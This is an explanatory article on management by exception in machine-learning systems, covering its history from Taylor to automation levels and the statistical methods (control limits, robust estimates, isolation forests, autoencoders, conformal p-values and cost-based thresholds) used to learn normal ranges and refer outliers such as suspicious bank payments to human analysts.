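# Management by exception in machine learning systems: learned normal ranges and the referral of outliers to analysts

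## What is management by exception, and what changes when a machine learns the norm?

Management by exception divides work between a routine process, which handles ordinary cases, and a person with authority over it, who sees only the cases that depart from what is normal. Managers applied the idea to factory reports at the start of the twentieth century. Lenders and insurers now apply it with software, and it is one candidate for supervising AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Machine learning has made possible a version in which a statistical model estimates the normal range, or norm, from past cases, called the reference data, instead of a person writing it down. The system clears cases inside the norm, meaning it settles them without a person. It flags the others and refers them to a human analyst, who decides.

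On a Thursday evening, a bank's customer spends 42 euros on groceries at a shop two streets from home. The bank receives the payment as a row of data listing the amount, time, shop, place and device. Its system compares the row with the customer's earlier payments and computes a score for how far it departs from them. The score is below the threshold at which the system stops clearing payments, so the money moves without anyone at the bank looking at the payment. The next morning, someone uses the same card on an unfamiliar device to buy 3,900 euros' worth of electronics for delivery to a new address. This score is above the threshold, so the system holds the payment and places it in a queue for an analyst, who reads the account's history, telephones the customer, and then releases the money or blocks it. The flag shows only that the payment was unusual for this customer. The analyst has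 to find out whether it was fraud, because the customer may have moved house and bought a television.

### The exception principle

The classic statement of management by exception is in *Shop Management*, a paper by the American engineer Frederick Taylor (1903) for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Taylor describes the manager of a large business who is swamped by letters and reports, and who initials each one because he believes that this keeps him in touch with the firm. Under Taylor's "exception principle", an assistant first goes through condensed reports and points out the "exceptions to the past averages or to the standards", both the especially good and the especially bad. After a few minutes' reading, the manager is free to think about policy and the fitness of his senior staff.

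Budgeting made the principle routine. A firm sets a figure for each cost and each product, compares it with the actual figure, and reports the difference (the variance) to a senior manager if it exceeds a chosen size. Accountants call variances favourable if they raise profit above the plan and adverse if they lower it. In practice managers attend mostly to large adverse variances, so they tend to miss the unusually good results that Taylor also wanted reported to them. A person chooses the norm in a budget, so a manager who finds it unreasonable knows whom to challenge.

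Computers became part of management by exception in the 1970s. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace this step to research on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated equipment and monitors it instead of operating it by hand. Software could easily do the job of Taylor's assistant. In 1988 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, included computers in his restatement of the principle: "lower-level managers or computers flag exceptions, which are routed to the manager".

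Wiener's version is stricter than Taylor's about what reaches the manager. Taylor wanted the summaries to cover every element of the business, with the exceptions marked, so his manager still had a limited view of ordinary work. Wiener wanted the manager to receive no reports about normal conditions. The bank's analyst works under Wiener's rule and sees only the flagged payments, not the thousands that went through that morning. Dekker and Woods doubt that good supervision works this way. They write that conventional accounts have the supervisor wait passively for reports of trouble, whereas studies of people at work found that effective supervisors actively seek information about the process and about how others are managing it.

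### The learned norm

When a model supplies the norm, the work runs as a loop:

1. The bank collects reference data, perhaps a year of past payments.
2. A model estimates from them which amounts, hours, shops and devices are usual, for each customer or for groups of similar customers.
3. The system scores each new payment by its distance from that norm.
4. It clears the payment or refers it, depending on the threshold.
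5. The analyst decides each referred case, and the system records the decision.
6. At intervals the bank estimates the norm afresh, with the new payments and the recorded decisions added to the reference data.

The fifth step covers only the payments that analysts open and judge. A payment cleared without review enters the next round of reference data as ordinary because nobody objected to it. Unless a customer complains later, there is no other evidence of whether it was in order.

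The larger change is that a learned norm describes only what has been usual. When a manager caps travel expenses at 5,000 euros, someone has decided what is acceptable. If a model learns the same limit because most past claims fell below it, nobody has judged whether those claims were acceptable. If a firm's suppliers have padded their invoices by a few per cent for years, the padding lies inside the norm, and an honest invoice could well stand out.

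Taylor complained that usual practice in the factories of his day was poor practice. He held that a first-class workman could in most cases do two to four times the average amount of work, and that workmen kept their pace down mainly so that employers would not learn how fast the work could go. A model fitted to such a shop's output records would have treated the slow work as normal and flagged the fast workman. Taylor's remedy was to time the work, derive standards from the timings and have a planning department maintain them. Under his exception principle, the manager's assistant could compare results with both past averages and standards. A learned system has only the past averages unless somebody deliberately adds standards.

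The same shift appears in the roles of a human supervisor. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) lists five roles that the engineer Thomas Sheridan identified in supervisory control: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. An airline pilot plans by working out what an instruction from air traffic control requires, and teaches by entering a heading or an altitude into the flight computer. The pilot can get either step wrong, but makes a specific entry that someone can check. When a machine learns the norm, most of the teaching comes from past cases. An analyst who joins when a case is referred intervenes in that case and may never have seen what the model learned from the data.

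Stated norms also go out of date. Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, point out that an organisation's procedures and goals keep changing after programmers have fixed a version of them in a computer system, so staff have to handle more and more cases by hand. A model can also follow details that no manager would have the patience to write down, such as the shopping hours of each of a million customers. In exchange, the bank loses a person who can explain why the range counted as normal includes what it does.

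To judge such a system, one needs to know how many real problems there are and how many of them it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real problems, precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the system flags. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and that the system flags 100 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent. The base rate is 0.2 per cent, precision is 10 per cent and recall is 50 per cent. A flagged payment is fifty times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random, but nine out of ten flagged payments are still legitimate because fraud is so rare. The bank can calculate precision from its analysts' decisions on flagged payments, but it cannot calculate recall this way because the other ten frauds are among the 9,900 cleared payments that nobody reviewed.

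### Bounded autonomy

The bank's system has bounded autonomy, meaning that it can act alone within stated limits but must hand over to a person outside them. Sheridan's scale of supervisory control, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, helps show how much autonomy that is. The scale runs from a machine that gives the person no help to one that acts without regard to the person.

| Level | What the machine does |
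|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports afterwards if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports afterwards only if its own rules call for a report |
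| 10 | Decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants |

Management by exception with a learned norm operates at more than one level of automation. A cleared payment goes through at about level 8, because a record is available to anyone who asks. A referred payment drops to between levels 1 and 4, depending on whether the analyst receives only the file or also a recommended decision. The score determines whether a customer's payment is cleared or referred on a given day.

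Dekker and Woods make two criticisms that apply to this switch. Sheridan's scale describes levels of automation but not how to decide when to move between them. And when crossing a threshold triggers the move, the work becomes either fully automatic or fully manual, so the human and machine never work on the problem together. Designers can reduce the second problem. The consultancy Blue Polaris describes mortgage software that verifies many kinds of income by itself. When it cannot, it opens a case for an adjudicator about the income alone. The adjudicator enters an assessment, and the software reruns the automated decision with the new figure. Blue Polaris is describing its own work and gives no error rates, but the example shows that a handover can cover one part of a case and leave the rest with the machine.

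Several other arrangements resemble management by exception. At level 5, a person approves every action, which aviation researchers call management by consent. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents to study how well people make informed decisions under this arrangement. Its drawback is that a person must approve even routine actions, such as every grocery purchase in the payment example.

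In aviation and the armed forces, "management by exception" usually means something close to level 6, where the machine acts on its own unless a person stops it. A survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, used the phrase for automation that can start actions by itself. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it left them in control, but their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the war in Iraq, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing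 and often wrong, and they lacked training in what Cummings calls a highly complex management-by-exception system.

The Patriot system and the bank's system differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A Patriot missile launches if the operator stays silent for ten seconds, whereas the bank's 3,900-euro payment stays on hold if the analyst is away, and the customer waits longer for a television. But the analyst has less control than the Patriot operator over payments that no one examines. The Patriot display at least showed the operator each proposed action, however briefly and badly, while the analyst has no chance to veto a cleared payment.

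Random auditing differs from referral by score, even when the same analysts do both. The bank selects cleared payments at random, regardless of their scores, and has people review them. An ordinary-looking payment can therefore receive human review, which would never happen through referral by score.

Referral of unusual cases is easy to confuse with deferral, in which a model hands over the cases where it is unsure of its own prediction. The two overlap, but a model can be unsure about an ordinary case or confident about an unusual one. A small payment at a petrol station may be ordinary for the customer and also be what a thief would try first with a stolen card. A model that sorts payments into fraudulent and honest might put the odds near even and defer, although the payment is within the norm. The same model might confidently label a purchase "honest" even though it is unlike anything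 in its reference data. Blue Polaris's mortgage software is closer to deferral, since it hands over income that it cannot verify, however common that kind of income may be.

### Anomalies and exceptions

Taylor called any departure from the average or the standard an "exception". Dekker and Woods separated exceptions from anomalies while studying how air traffic controllers would supervise aircraft that choose their own routes. They complain that the literature on supervisory control had blurred the two. For them, an anomaly is behaviour of the underlying process that deviates from standards or expectations. An exception is a judgement that those in charge are not handling the situation well, or will not be able to as it develops. This distinction carries over to learned systems with little change. In those systems the software is in charge, an anomaly is a case that departs from the norm,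 and an exception is a case that the software may not settle by itself, so a person must decide.

An anomaly is not always an exception. Suppose a conflict detector predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. This is an anomaly because it departs from what the process should be doing. But if both crews have noticed and are already turning away from each other, the controller has no reason to intervene, and intervening could make matters worse.

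An exception can occur without an anomaly. At a company where Strong and Miller studied how staff filled orders, the computer system assigned each order to a plant, and order processors routinely corrected inappropriate assignments before the system forwarded them. The software could mishandle even an ordinary order, and people who knew the business could tell when it had.

A learned system detects unusual cases and treats them as the ones that need a person's attention. If a case is unusual but harmless, as with the two aircraft, an analyst spends ten minutes on it for nothing. The system also misses problems that look normal, as it would at the order desk. Strong and Miller's staff caught the bad assignments because they were handling the work anyway and had learned what to look for, but that safeguard disappears once people see only the unusual cases.

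How often this happens depends on how common exceptions are. Strong and Miller define exceptions as cases that a computer system cannot process correctly without manual intervention. These include errors, requests to depart from standard procedure, and situations the system was not designed for. Strong and Miller found exceptions to be frequent at the one company they studied, although managers and researchers tend to assume that such cases are rare and random. The earlier office studies they review also found exceptions to be frequent, sometimes so frequent that staff had developed set routines for them. This is a problem for a system that estimates its norm from past data, because a type of case that the software gets wrong every day is normal when judged by frequency.

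## How does a system infer a normal range from past data?

A system infers a normal range by summarising past cases, then measures how far a new case lies from that summary. For a single number, such as an invoice amount, an average and a measure of spread may be enough. A card payment with dozens of features needs a more elaborate method, as does a normal range that varies from customer to customer. Most methods need no labelled examples of fraud or error, which suits organisations that have few, but they rely on the past cases being mostly ordinary.

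### Control limits

The American physicist Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s to show factory inspectors when a production process had changed. Inspectors measure a sample of past output and calculate its mean, m, and its standard deviation, s, which describes how far values typically lie from the mean. For n values x₁ to xₙ, s is the square root of Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1). The control limits are m − 3s and m + 3s, and inspectors investigate any later value outside them.

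If the values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 0.27 per cent of ordinary values, or one in 370, fall outside these limits by chance. Amounts of money seldom follow that distribution, because most are small and a few are very large, so more ordinary values land above the upper limit than a normal distribution would produce. *Variational autoencoders for multivariate time series outlier detection* (Fajt Mayer, Quaratino and Cordero Romero, 2024) reports that control charts are still common in work on financial and banking data because they reveal shifts in the mean or the variance over time.

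Users of control charts divide the work into a set-up phase and a monitoring phase. During set-up, they calculate trial limits from past data and investigate every value outside them. They remove the values that have a specific cause, such as a broken tool, and recalculate until the rest look stable. They then fix the limits and compare new values with them, so a new value cannot affect the range used to judge it. A person also examines suspicious past values before they become part of the norm. A bank that fits a model to a million past payments can have people examine only a small fraction of them.

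### Robust estimates

Suppose a firm has ten past invoices from the same cleaning contractor, for 98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 160 euros, and the last contains a typing error. The mean is 106 and the sample standard deviation is about 19. The upper control limit is about 163, so the invoice for 160 euros passes.

The wrong invoice passes because it widened the range used to check it. It raises the mean by 6 euros, but it has a much larger effect on the standard deviation, whose formula squares each distance from the mean. This invoice contributes 2,916 of the 3,252 total of squared distances. Statisticians call the effect masking. No value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the sample's mean, and for ten values that maximum is 2.85. Three-sigma limits calculated from ten invoices would therefore always pass all ten, even if the typing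 error had turned the last one into 160,000 euros.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) resist masking. The median is the middle value, here 100. The MAD is the median of the invoices' distances from that value. The distances are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 60, so the MAD is 1. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation of normally distributed data, which gives 1.48. The normal range extends three times this amount on either side of the median, from about 95.6 to 104.4 euros, so the firm flags the invoice for 160 euros.

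| Estimate | Centre | Spread | Normal range | Invoice for 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation, all ten invoices | 106 | 19.0 | 49.0 to 163.0 | Passes |
| Mean and standard deviation, without the wrong invoice | 100 | 1.2 | 96.3 to 103.7 | Flagged |
| Median and scaled MAD, all ten invoices | 100 | 1.48 | 95.6 to 104.4 | Flagged |

The robust range is close to the one the firm would have obtained by removing the error first. The median and the MAD can still reflect the rest of the data when nearly half the values are wildly wrong, whereas a single extreme value can badly distort the mean. However, if more than half the invoices are for exactly the same amount, the MAD is zero, and the system flags an invoice that differs by one cent. A firm with fixed monthly fees therefore has to set a minimum width for the range. Robust estimates also protect only against errors in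 a minority of the data, so they do not expose padding that affects most of a supplier's invoices.

### Norms that depend on the case

A single range for all of a firm's suppliers would have to be wide enough for the largest, so it would not flag a small supplier's invoice for ten times the usual amount. Likewise, a toy shop's normal December takings would be unusual in February, so a range that covers both months will miss many February outliers.

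*Stacking machine-learning models for anomaly detection* (Maddaloni, Continanza and colleagues, 2022) describes how European central banks check commercial banks' reports by comparing AnaCredit, a new register of individual loans, with older aggregate statistics on the same lending. The existing checks flagged any gap above a set percentage, which for each series was the same for every bank and date. The team at the Banca d'Italia, Italy's central bank, wanted limits that were specific to each bank and could change over time. They trained a robust regression and two neural networks on the relationship between the two sources. A further model combined the three outputs, using labels drawn partly from checks with the reporting banks. It scored higher on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, than any of the three models alone.

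A simpler remedy is to split the reference data by season, size or peer group and estimate a median and a MAD for each group. This leaves less data per group. An insurer that divides 60,000 claims by 12 months, 5 sizes of business and 20 trades has 1,200 groups with an average of 50 claims each, and some will have only a handful, too few to estimate a range reliably. Merging groups gives each range more data but brings back some of the differences that the split was supposed to remove.

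A quantile regression forest, which the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2006, finds useful groupings from the data. A quantile is a cut-off below which a given share of values lies, so that 99 per cent of values lie below the 0.99 quantile. The forest estimates quantiles that depend on the features of the case, written x:

1. It grows several hundred decision trees on random samples of past cases. Each tree splits the cases repeatedly by features such as the month or the number of employees, until similar values end up together in small groups called leaves.
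2. It runs the new case through every tree and finds the past cases that share its leaf.
3. It gives each past case i a weight wᵢ(x), which is its share of that leaf averaged over all the trees. The weights add up to 1.
4. For any value y, it adds up the weights of the past cases whose values are at most y. The sum, F(y | x), estimates how many comparable cases lie at or below y.
5. It takes the values between two quantiles of F, such as 0.005 and 0.995, as the normal range.

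The range is wider where comparable cases varied more. Staff at the Banca d'Italia have used such forests to check the numbers of debit cards that banks report. Estimating a 0.995 quantile takes hundreds of comparable cases, and if there are too few, the leaves include less similar ones. Each quantile is a value that some past case had, so the range cannot extend beyond the largest value in the reference data, even when a business is growing fast.

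### Isolation forests

A payment can be odd because of a combination of features, each of which is ordinary by itself. A customer may often shop at night and often spend 2,000 euros, but never both at once. An isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou published in 2008, scores all the features of a case together. It exploits the fact that random cuts through the data tend to separate an unusual case from the others sooner than an ordinary one:

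1. Draw a small random sample of past cases, commonly 256.
2. Pick a feature at random, and cut the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values.
3. Keep cutting each part in the same way until every case is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.
4. Grow about a hundred such trees and calculate h(x), the average number of cuts that it takes to isolate case x.
5. Convert this to a score, s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n)), where c(n) is the average number of cuts to expect in a sample of size n.

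A score near 1 means that very few cuts were enough to isolate an item, and scores of about 0.5 or lower are ordinary. Among the ten invoices, the first random cut falls somewhere between 98 and 160 euros. It has a 58 in 62 chance (94 per cent) of landing between 102 and 160 and isolating the erroneous 160-euro invoice at once, but only a 1 in 62 chance of isolating the 98-euro invoice.

### Autoencoders

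An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a case into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Training adjusts the network to make the rebuilt version x̂ as close as possible to the original x across the reference data. The usual measure of the difference is the mean squared error over the d features, (1/d) Σ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)². Because the few numbers cannot hold every detail, the network learns the patterns that recur in the data. It rebuilds a case that breaks those patterns less accurately, and this reconstruction error serves as the case's anomaly score.

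Fajt Mayer and colleagues, who work at the European Central Bank (ECB), tried this on the monthly balance sheets of about 2,850 euro area banks. Nobody had run outlier detection on this dataset before, so there were no labelled errors to learn from. The network takes in twelve months of one bank's figures, 1,896 numbers in all, and compresses them to 19. It is a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder (the compressing half) produces a mean and a variance for each compressed number, and the decoder (the rebuilding half) works from a random draw z. Training maximises

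E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where the expectation is over the encoder's distribution q(z | x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder when its distribution strays from a standard normal distribution p(z), which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual balance sheets. The team also kept the decoder from having more layers than the encoder. A decoder that is too powerful can learn to rebuild the errors in its training data, and those errors would then score as normal.

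The ECB team set its threshold at a high percentile of the reconstruction errors, which limits how many observations the system flags. At the 99.9th percentile, the system flags one observation in a thousand, however many mistakes the data contain. The team wanted this limit because staff at national central banks have to deal with the flags. To rank discrepancies in large balances higher, the team also multiplied each error by 1 + 100α², where α reflects the item's share of the country's total bank assets.

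To test the model, the team copied the previous month's figures with small random changes and added large artificial errors. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, precision was 14 per cent and recall 94 per cent. At the 99.9th percentile, precision rose to 100 per cent but recall fell to 12 per cent. The team chose the 99.35th percentile, which gave precision of 98 per cent and recall of 89 per cent. In a comparison on twelve countries, ARIMA, an older method that forecasts each value from the series' own past, had precision of 15 per cent and recall of 57 per cent. ARIMA took more than 16 hours to run, while the autoencoder took ten minutes.

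These results probably overstate the autoencoder's accuracy. The planted errors were 3 to 20 times a series' standard deviation, so the test shows little about how well the model detects subtle misreporting. The scores at the three thresholds are also consistent with each other only if roughly 0.7 per cent of the observations were errors, although the paper describes planting at most 0.1 per cent. If errors were that rare, a threshold at the 99.35th percentile would flag at least five correct observations for every wrong one. In August 2024 the model was not yet in production, and the team was planning a pipeline that would send flags to the national central banks and collect their feedback.

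### Conformal p-values

A reconstruction error of 0.8 does not tell an analyst how often an ordinary case would score as high. Conformal p-values translate any anomaly score into such a frequency. The system sets aside n reference cases that it did not use to train the model, scores them, and compares the new case with them:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 reference payments score at least as high as a new payment, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A bank that accepts a false-alarm rate α of 1 per cent flags the payment, because 0.005 is below 0.01.

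The method guarantees that an ordinary case has a probability of at most α of receiving a p-value of α or less. If a new payment is of the same kind as the 999 reference payments, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are ranked by score, so its chance of being among the top ten is at most 10 in 1,000. This holds regardless of how the model works or the shape of the data, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that any reordering of the 1,000 payments would have been equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. Payments stop meeting it when customers change their habits, which is one reason to update the norm.

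The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a useless model that assigned scores at random would satisfy it. The guarantee also does not ensure good precision. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments with 20 frauds, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 100 false alarms, so precision would be about 17 per cent even if the system caught every fraud.

Small reference sets limit what the method can detect, because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples in the set. When the reference set is the nine correct cleaning invoices, a new invoice for 160 euros and one for a million euros both get a p-value of 0.1. A bank looking for a few frauds among many payments therefore needs a large reference set.

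Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee is also an average over all the reference sets a bank might have drawn. A bank has only one set, and an unlucky one will produce too many false alarms for as long as the bank uses it. With 999 reference cases and α at 1 per cent, the actual false-alarm rate lies between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent for 95 per cent of reference sets. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of users, say 90 per cent, though tests that use them sometimes detect fewer outliers.

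Sharing a reference set also makes the p-values of different payments depend on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the reference scores happen to be low, every new payment looks more extreme. This dependence makes it harder for a bank to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among its flagged cases. The standard way to limit that rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The bank sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k cases, where q is the false discovery rate it will tolerate.

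Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure's guarantee still holds on average when the p-values share a reference set. But a shared reference set invalidates Fisher's combination test, which pools p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With a nominal error rate of 5 per cent and a batch three times the size of the reference set, the test's actual error rate approaches 20.5 per cent in large samples. More recently, *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derived upper bounds on the share of false flags that hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so a user can choose the threshold after seeing the scores.

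### What the reference data must be like

All of these methods assume that the history is mostly sound, relevant to the new cases and large enough. Keeping it relevant can mean discarding data. AnaCredit reporting began in September 2018, but Maddaloni and colleagues used only data from December 2018 onwards, because banks were still adjusting to the new rules and their first reports were unstable. Including those reports would have built that instability into the normal range. The ECB's balance-sheet data may have a similar problem. The dataset goes back to 2007, but it began with only about 250 banks, and those added in the last big expansion were asked for figures back to at least December 2019. For many banks, the history may therefore start just before the pandemic.

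Soundness is harder to ensure, because reference data usually contain frauds or errors that nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) analyse how this contamination affects conformal p-values in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. Hidden frauds in the reference set tend to have high scores, so they mask a new fraud by making it look less extreme, as in the example of the cleaning invoices. If 10 of the 999 reference payments are unnoticed frauds that all score higher than a new one, the new fraud's p-value is at least 11/1,000, and a bank with a 1 per cent limit clears it.

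For a set with n₀ sound cases and n₁ hidden outliers, Bashari and colleagues prove that an ordinary case has a false-alarm probability of at most

α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − E[F₁(Q)]),

where Q is the score threshold and F₁(Q) is the share of the hidden outliers that score at or below it. If the model is reasonably accurate, many hidden outliers score above Q, the bracket is positive, and false alarms drop below α. The bank pays for this in missed frauds. If the hidden outliers score lower than sound cases, the bracket can turn negative and the false-alarm rate can exceed α. The paper treats this as possible but uncommon, and in its experiments on nine datasets contamination consistently led to fewer false alarms than the limit allowed.

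Deleting the highest-scoring reference cases to remove hidden outliers also removes legitimate cases that happen to be unusual, so the normal range becomes too narrow and false alarms rise above the limit. Bashari and colleagues propose instead that a person examine a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, perhaps 50, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this increased detection most when the false-alarm limit was low and the reference set held few hidden outliers. The review resembles the inspection done when a control chart is set up, but is small enough for an organisation to carry out.

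Repeated errors do even more damage. In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) duplicated the anomalies in their datasets up to six times and measured the effect on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case (0.5 is no better than chance). With six copies, the median AUROC of methods that use no labels fell by 16 per cent. It hardly changed for methods trained on fully labelled anomalies, because they do not depend on anomalies being rare.

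### How the methods compare

*ADBench* was for several years the standard comparison of methods for tabular data. Han and colleagues ran 30 algorithms on 57 datasets and found that none of the 14 methods that work without labels was statistically better than the rest. Some neural networks did worse than much older methods. Performance depended on whether the anomalies in the data were of the kind the method assumes. Nearest neighbours, which scores a case by its distance to the kth closest reference case, was best at detecting cases far from all others. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a case with the density around its neighbours, was best for cases that are unusual only relative to those nearby. When 1 per cent of the anomalies were labelled, most of the methods designed for partial labels beat the best method that used none.

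In *MacrOData*, a much larger comparison, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods on 2,446 datasets and got a different ranking. They argue that most anomalies in *ADBench* resemble random noise far from the ordinary data, which favours nearest neighbours. Their comparison includes pretrained models, which learn to recognise outliers from many other tables before they are applied to the user's data. The table gives the average rank of seven methods by AUPRC, which averages precision over different levels of recall. Lower ranks are better.

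| Method | How it scores a case | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Pretrained network that compares the case with the reference data in one pass | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Several models that describe the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD | Pretrained network; average error in predicting each feature | 5.22 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around the case compared with density around its neighbours | 6.20 |
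| FoMo-0D | Earlier pretrained network that works in one pass | 6.20 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the kth closest reference case | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate the case | 9.56 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that pretrained models now lead in both accuracy and speed, and that EGMM is the only older method that keeps up. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because the same research group built OutFormer. About a third of the datasets are simulations drawn from the same families of distributions as OutFormer's training tables. All the methods received reference data free of anomalies, which few organisations have. The researchers also dropped real datasets in which a classifier trained on labels could not tell anomalies from ordinary cases, so the comparison leaves out the harmful cases that look most normal. Supervised methods, which learn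 from labelled anomalies, still did significantly better than all the methods that used no labels.

*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces OutFormer, a network trained entirely on simulated tables with labelled outliers. A user supplies reference data and new cases, and the network scores the new cases without any further training or tuning. Across more than 1,500 real datasets, OutFormer was statistically level with plain nearest neighbours on AUROC and significantly better on AUPRC. AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which is the part that analysts see, so the gain could matter in practice. But OutFormer learned to recognise outliers only from the kinds that its developers chose to simulate.

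The same paper helps explain the isolation forest's low rank. In simulated tables where outliers broke the usual relationship between features without necessarily having extreme values, the isolation forest scored 0.68 on AUROC and nearest neighbours scored 0.85. Each random cut uses only one feature, so a broken relationship between features is hard for the forest to detect.

The evidence on time series, such as a company's daily sales or a server's load, is less settled. *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (2025) cites a 2022 comparison in which no algorithm clearly outperformed the rest and simple methods often did as well as complex ones. A later study of 58 datasets, *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), found that classical forecasting was enough for seasonal patterns, but neural networks did better on complex real-world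 data.

Pretrained models can also supply the normal range. Some forecast a series they were not trained on, and others fill in stretches that the user has hidden. The anomaly score is the difference between the predicted and actual values. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) applies ten such models to anomaly detection without adjusting them to the new data. The normal range then comes partly from other organisations' data, which helps a firm with little past data, as long as its business resembles theirs.

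The models differ widely in quality. Across ten collections of series, *Anlu* (2026) reports an average rank of 2.60 for the pretrained model TimeRCD and 9.70 for another, Time-MoE. On the largest collection, with 228 series, TimeRCD scored 41 out of 100 on a version of F1 and Time-MoE scored 8. Methods trained on the series themselves are no more consistent. In *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026), a different earlier method came first on each of three test series. One of them, CARLA, reached an AUROC of 0.70 on spacecraft data but 0.39, worse than chance, on data from a server. Both papers promote their own new methods, so these results come from developers' tests.

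*Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that several popular collections of test series used to compare detection methods have flaws that make results unreliable, and that AUROC and AUPRC can mislead when anomalies are very rare. The paper instead uses a collection of 250 series and counts how often a method gives its highest score to the true anomaly. A firm choosing a method for its own data will learn more from trying a few on past cases that its analysts have already checked than from published test results.

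## Where should the line between normal and exceptional be drawn?

A scoring method orders cases from ordinary to unusual, but someone has to choose the score at which the system starts referring them to analysts. Conventional cut-offs, such as three standard deviations or the 99th percentile, fix roughly how often an ordinary case is referred. They don't reflect the harm from a missed problem or the cost of an analyst's time, and the right cut-off depends on both.

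### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is a real problem, L the loss that a review would prevent if it is one, and c the cost of the review. If the system clears the case, the organisation can expect to lose p × L that a review would have saved. If the system refers the case, the organisation pays c. Referral is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L.

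If a review costs 20 euros and catching a fraudulent payment prevents a loss of 2,000 euros, the line is at a fraud probability of 20/2,000, or 1 per cent. A bank that uses this threshold will send its analysts some payments that are almost 99 per cent likely to be legitimate.

L covers only the loss that review prevents. If analysts recognise four frauds in five, a review prevents 1,600 euros on average instead of 2,000, and the line rises to 1.25 per cent. L also differs from case to case. If L is the full amount of the payment, the line is about 0.5 per cent for a 3,900-euro electronics purchase and about 48 per cent for 42 euros of groceries. A single threshold for all payments therefore sends analysts too many small payments and too few large ones.

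A bank that never discusses these costs still makes an assumption about them. If it sets the line at 5 per cent to get a convenient number of flags, and a review costs 20 euros, it is acting as if a review prevented a loss of only 400 euros.

C. K. Chow worked out the general form of the rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads handwritten digits can either name the digit or reject the image and leave it to a person. In Chow's cost model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* sets it out, errors and rejections each have a cost, and the expected total is lowest if the machine rejects whenever the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs ten times as much as a rejection, the machine should reject any image it has more than a 10 per cent chance of misreading. Clearing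 a payment is a guess that it is honest, which is wrong with probability p, so Chow's rule gives the same line as the bank's.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold. Cases exactly at a 1 per cent line have a 1 per cent chance of being problems, so clearing 1,000 more of them lets through about ten problems. The cases nearest the line are therefore the ones to look at when deciding whether to move it.

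Missing a problem and raising a false alarm may do very different amounts of harm. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, study a model that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. For illustration, they treat a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to review a case, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, the system should refer a day it predicts to be safe when the chance of error is above 1 per cent, and a day it predicts to be warm only when the chance is above 33 per cent.

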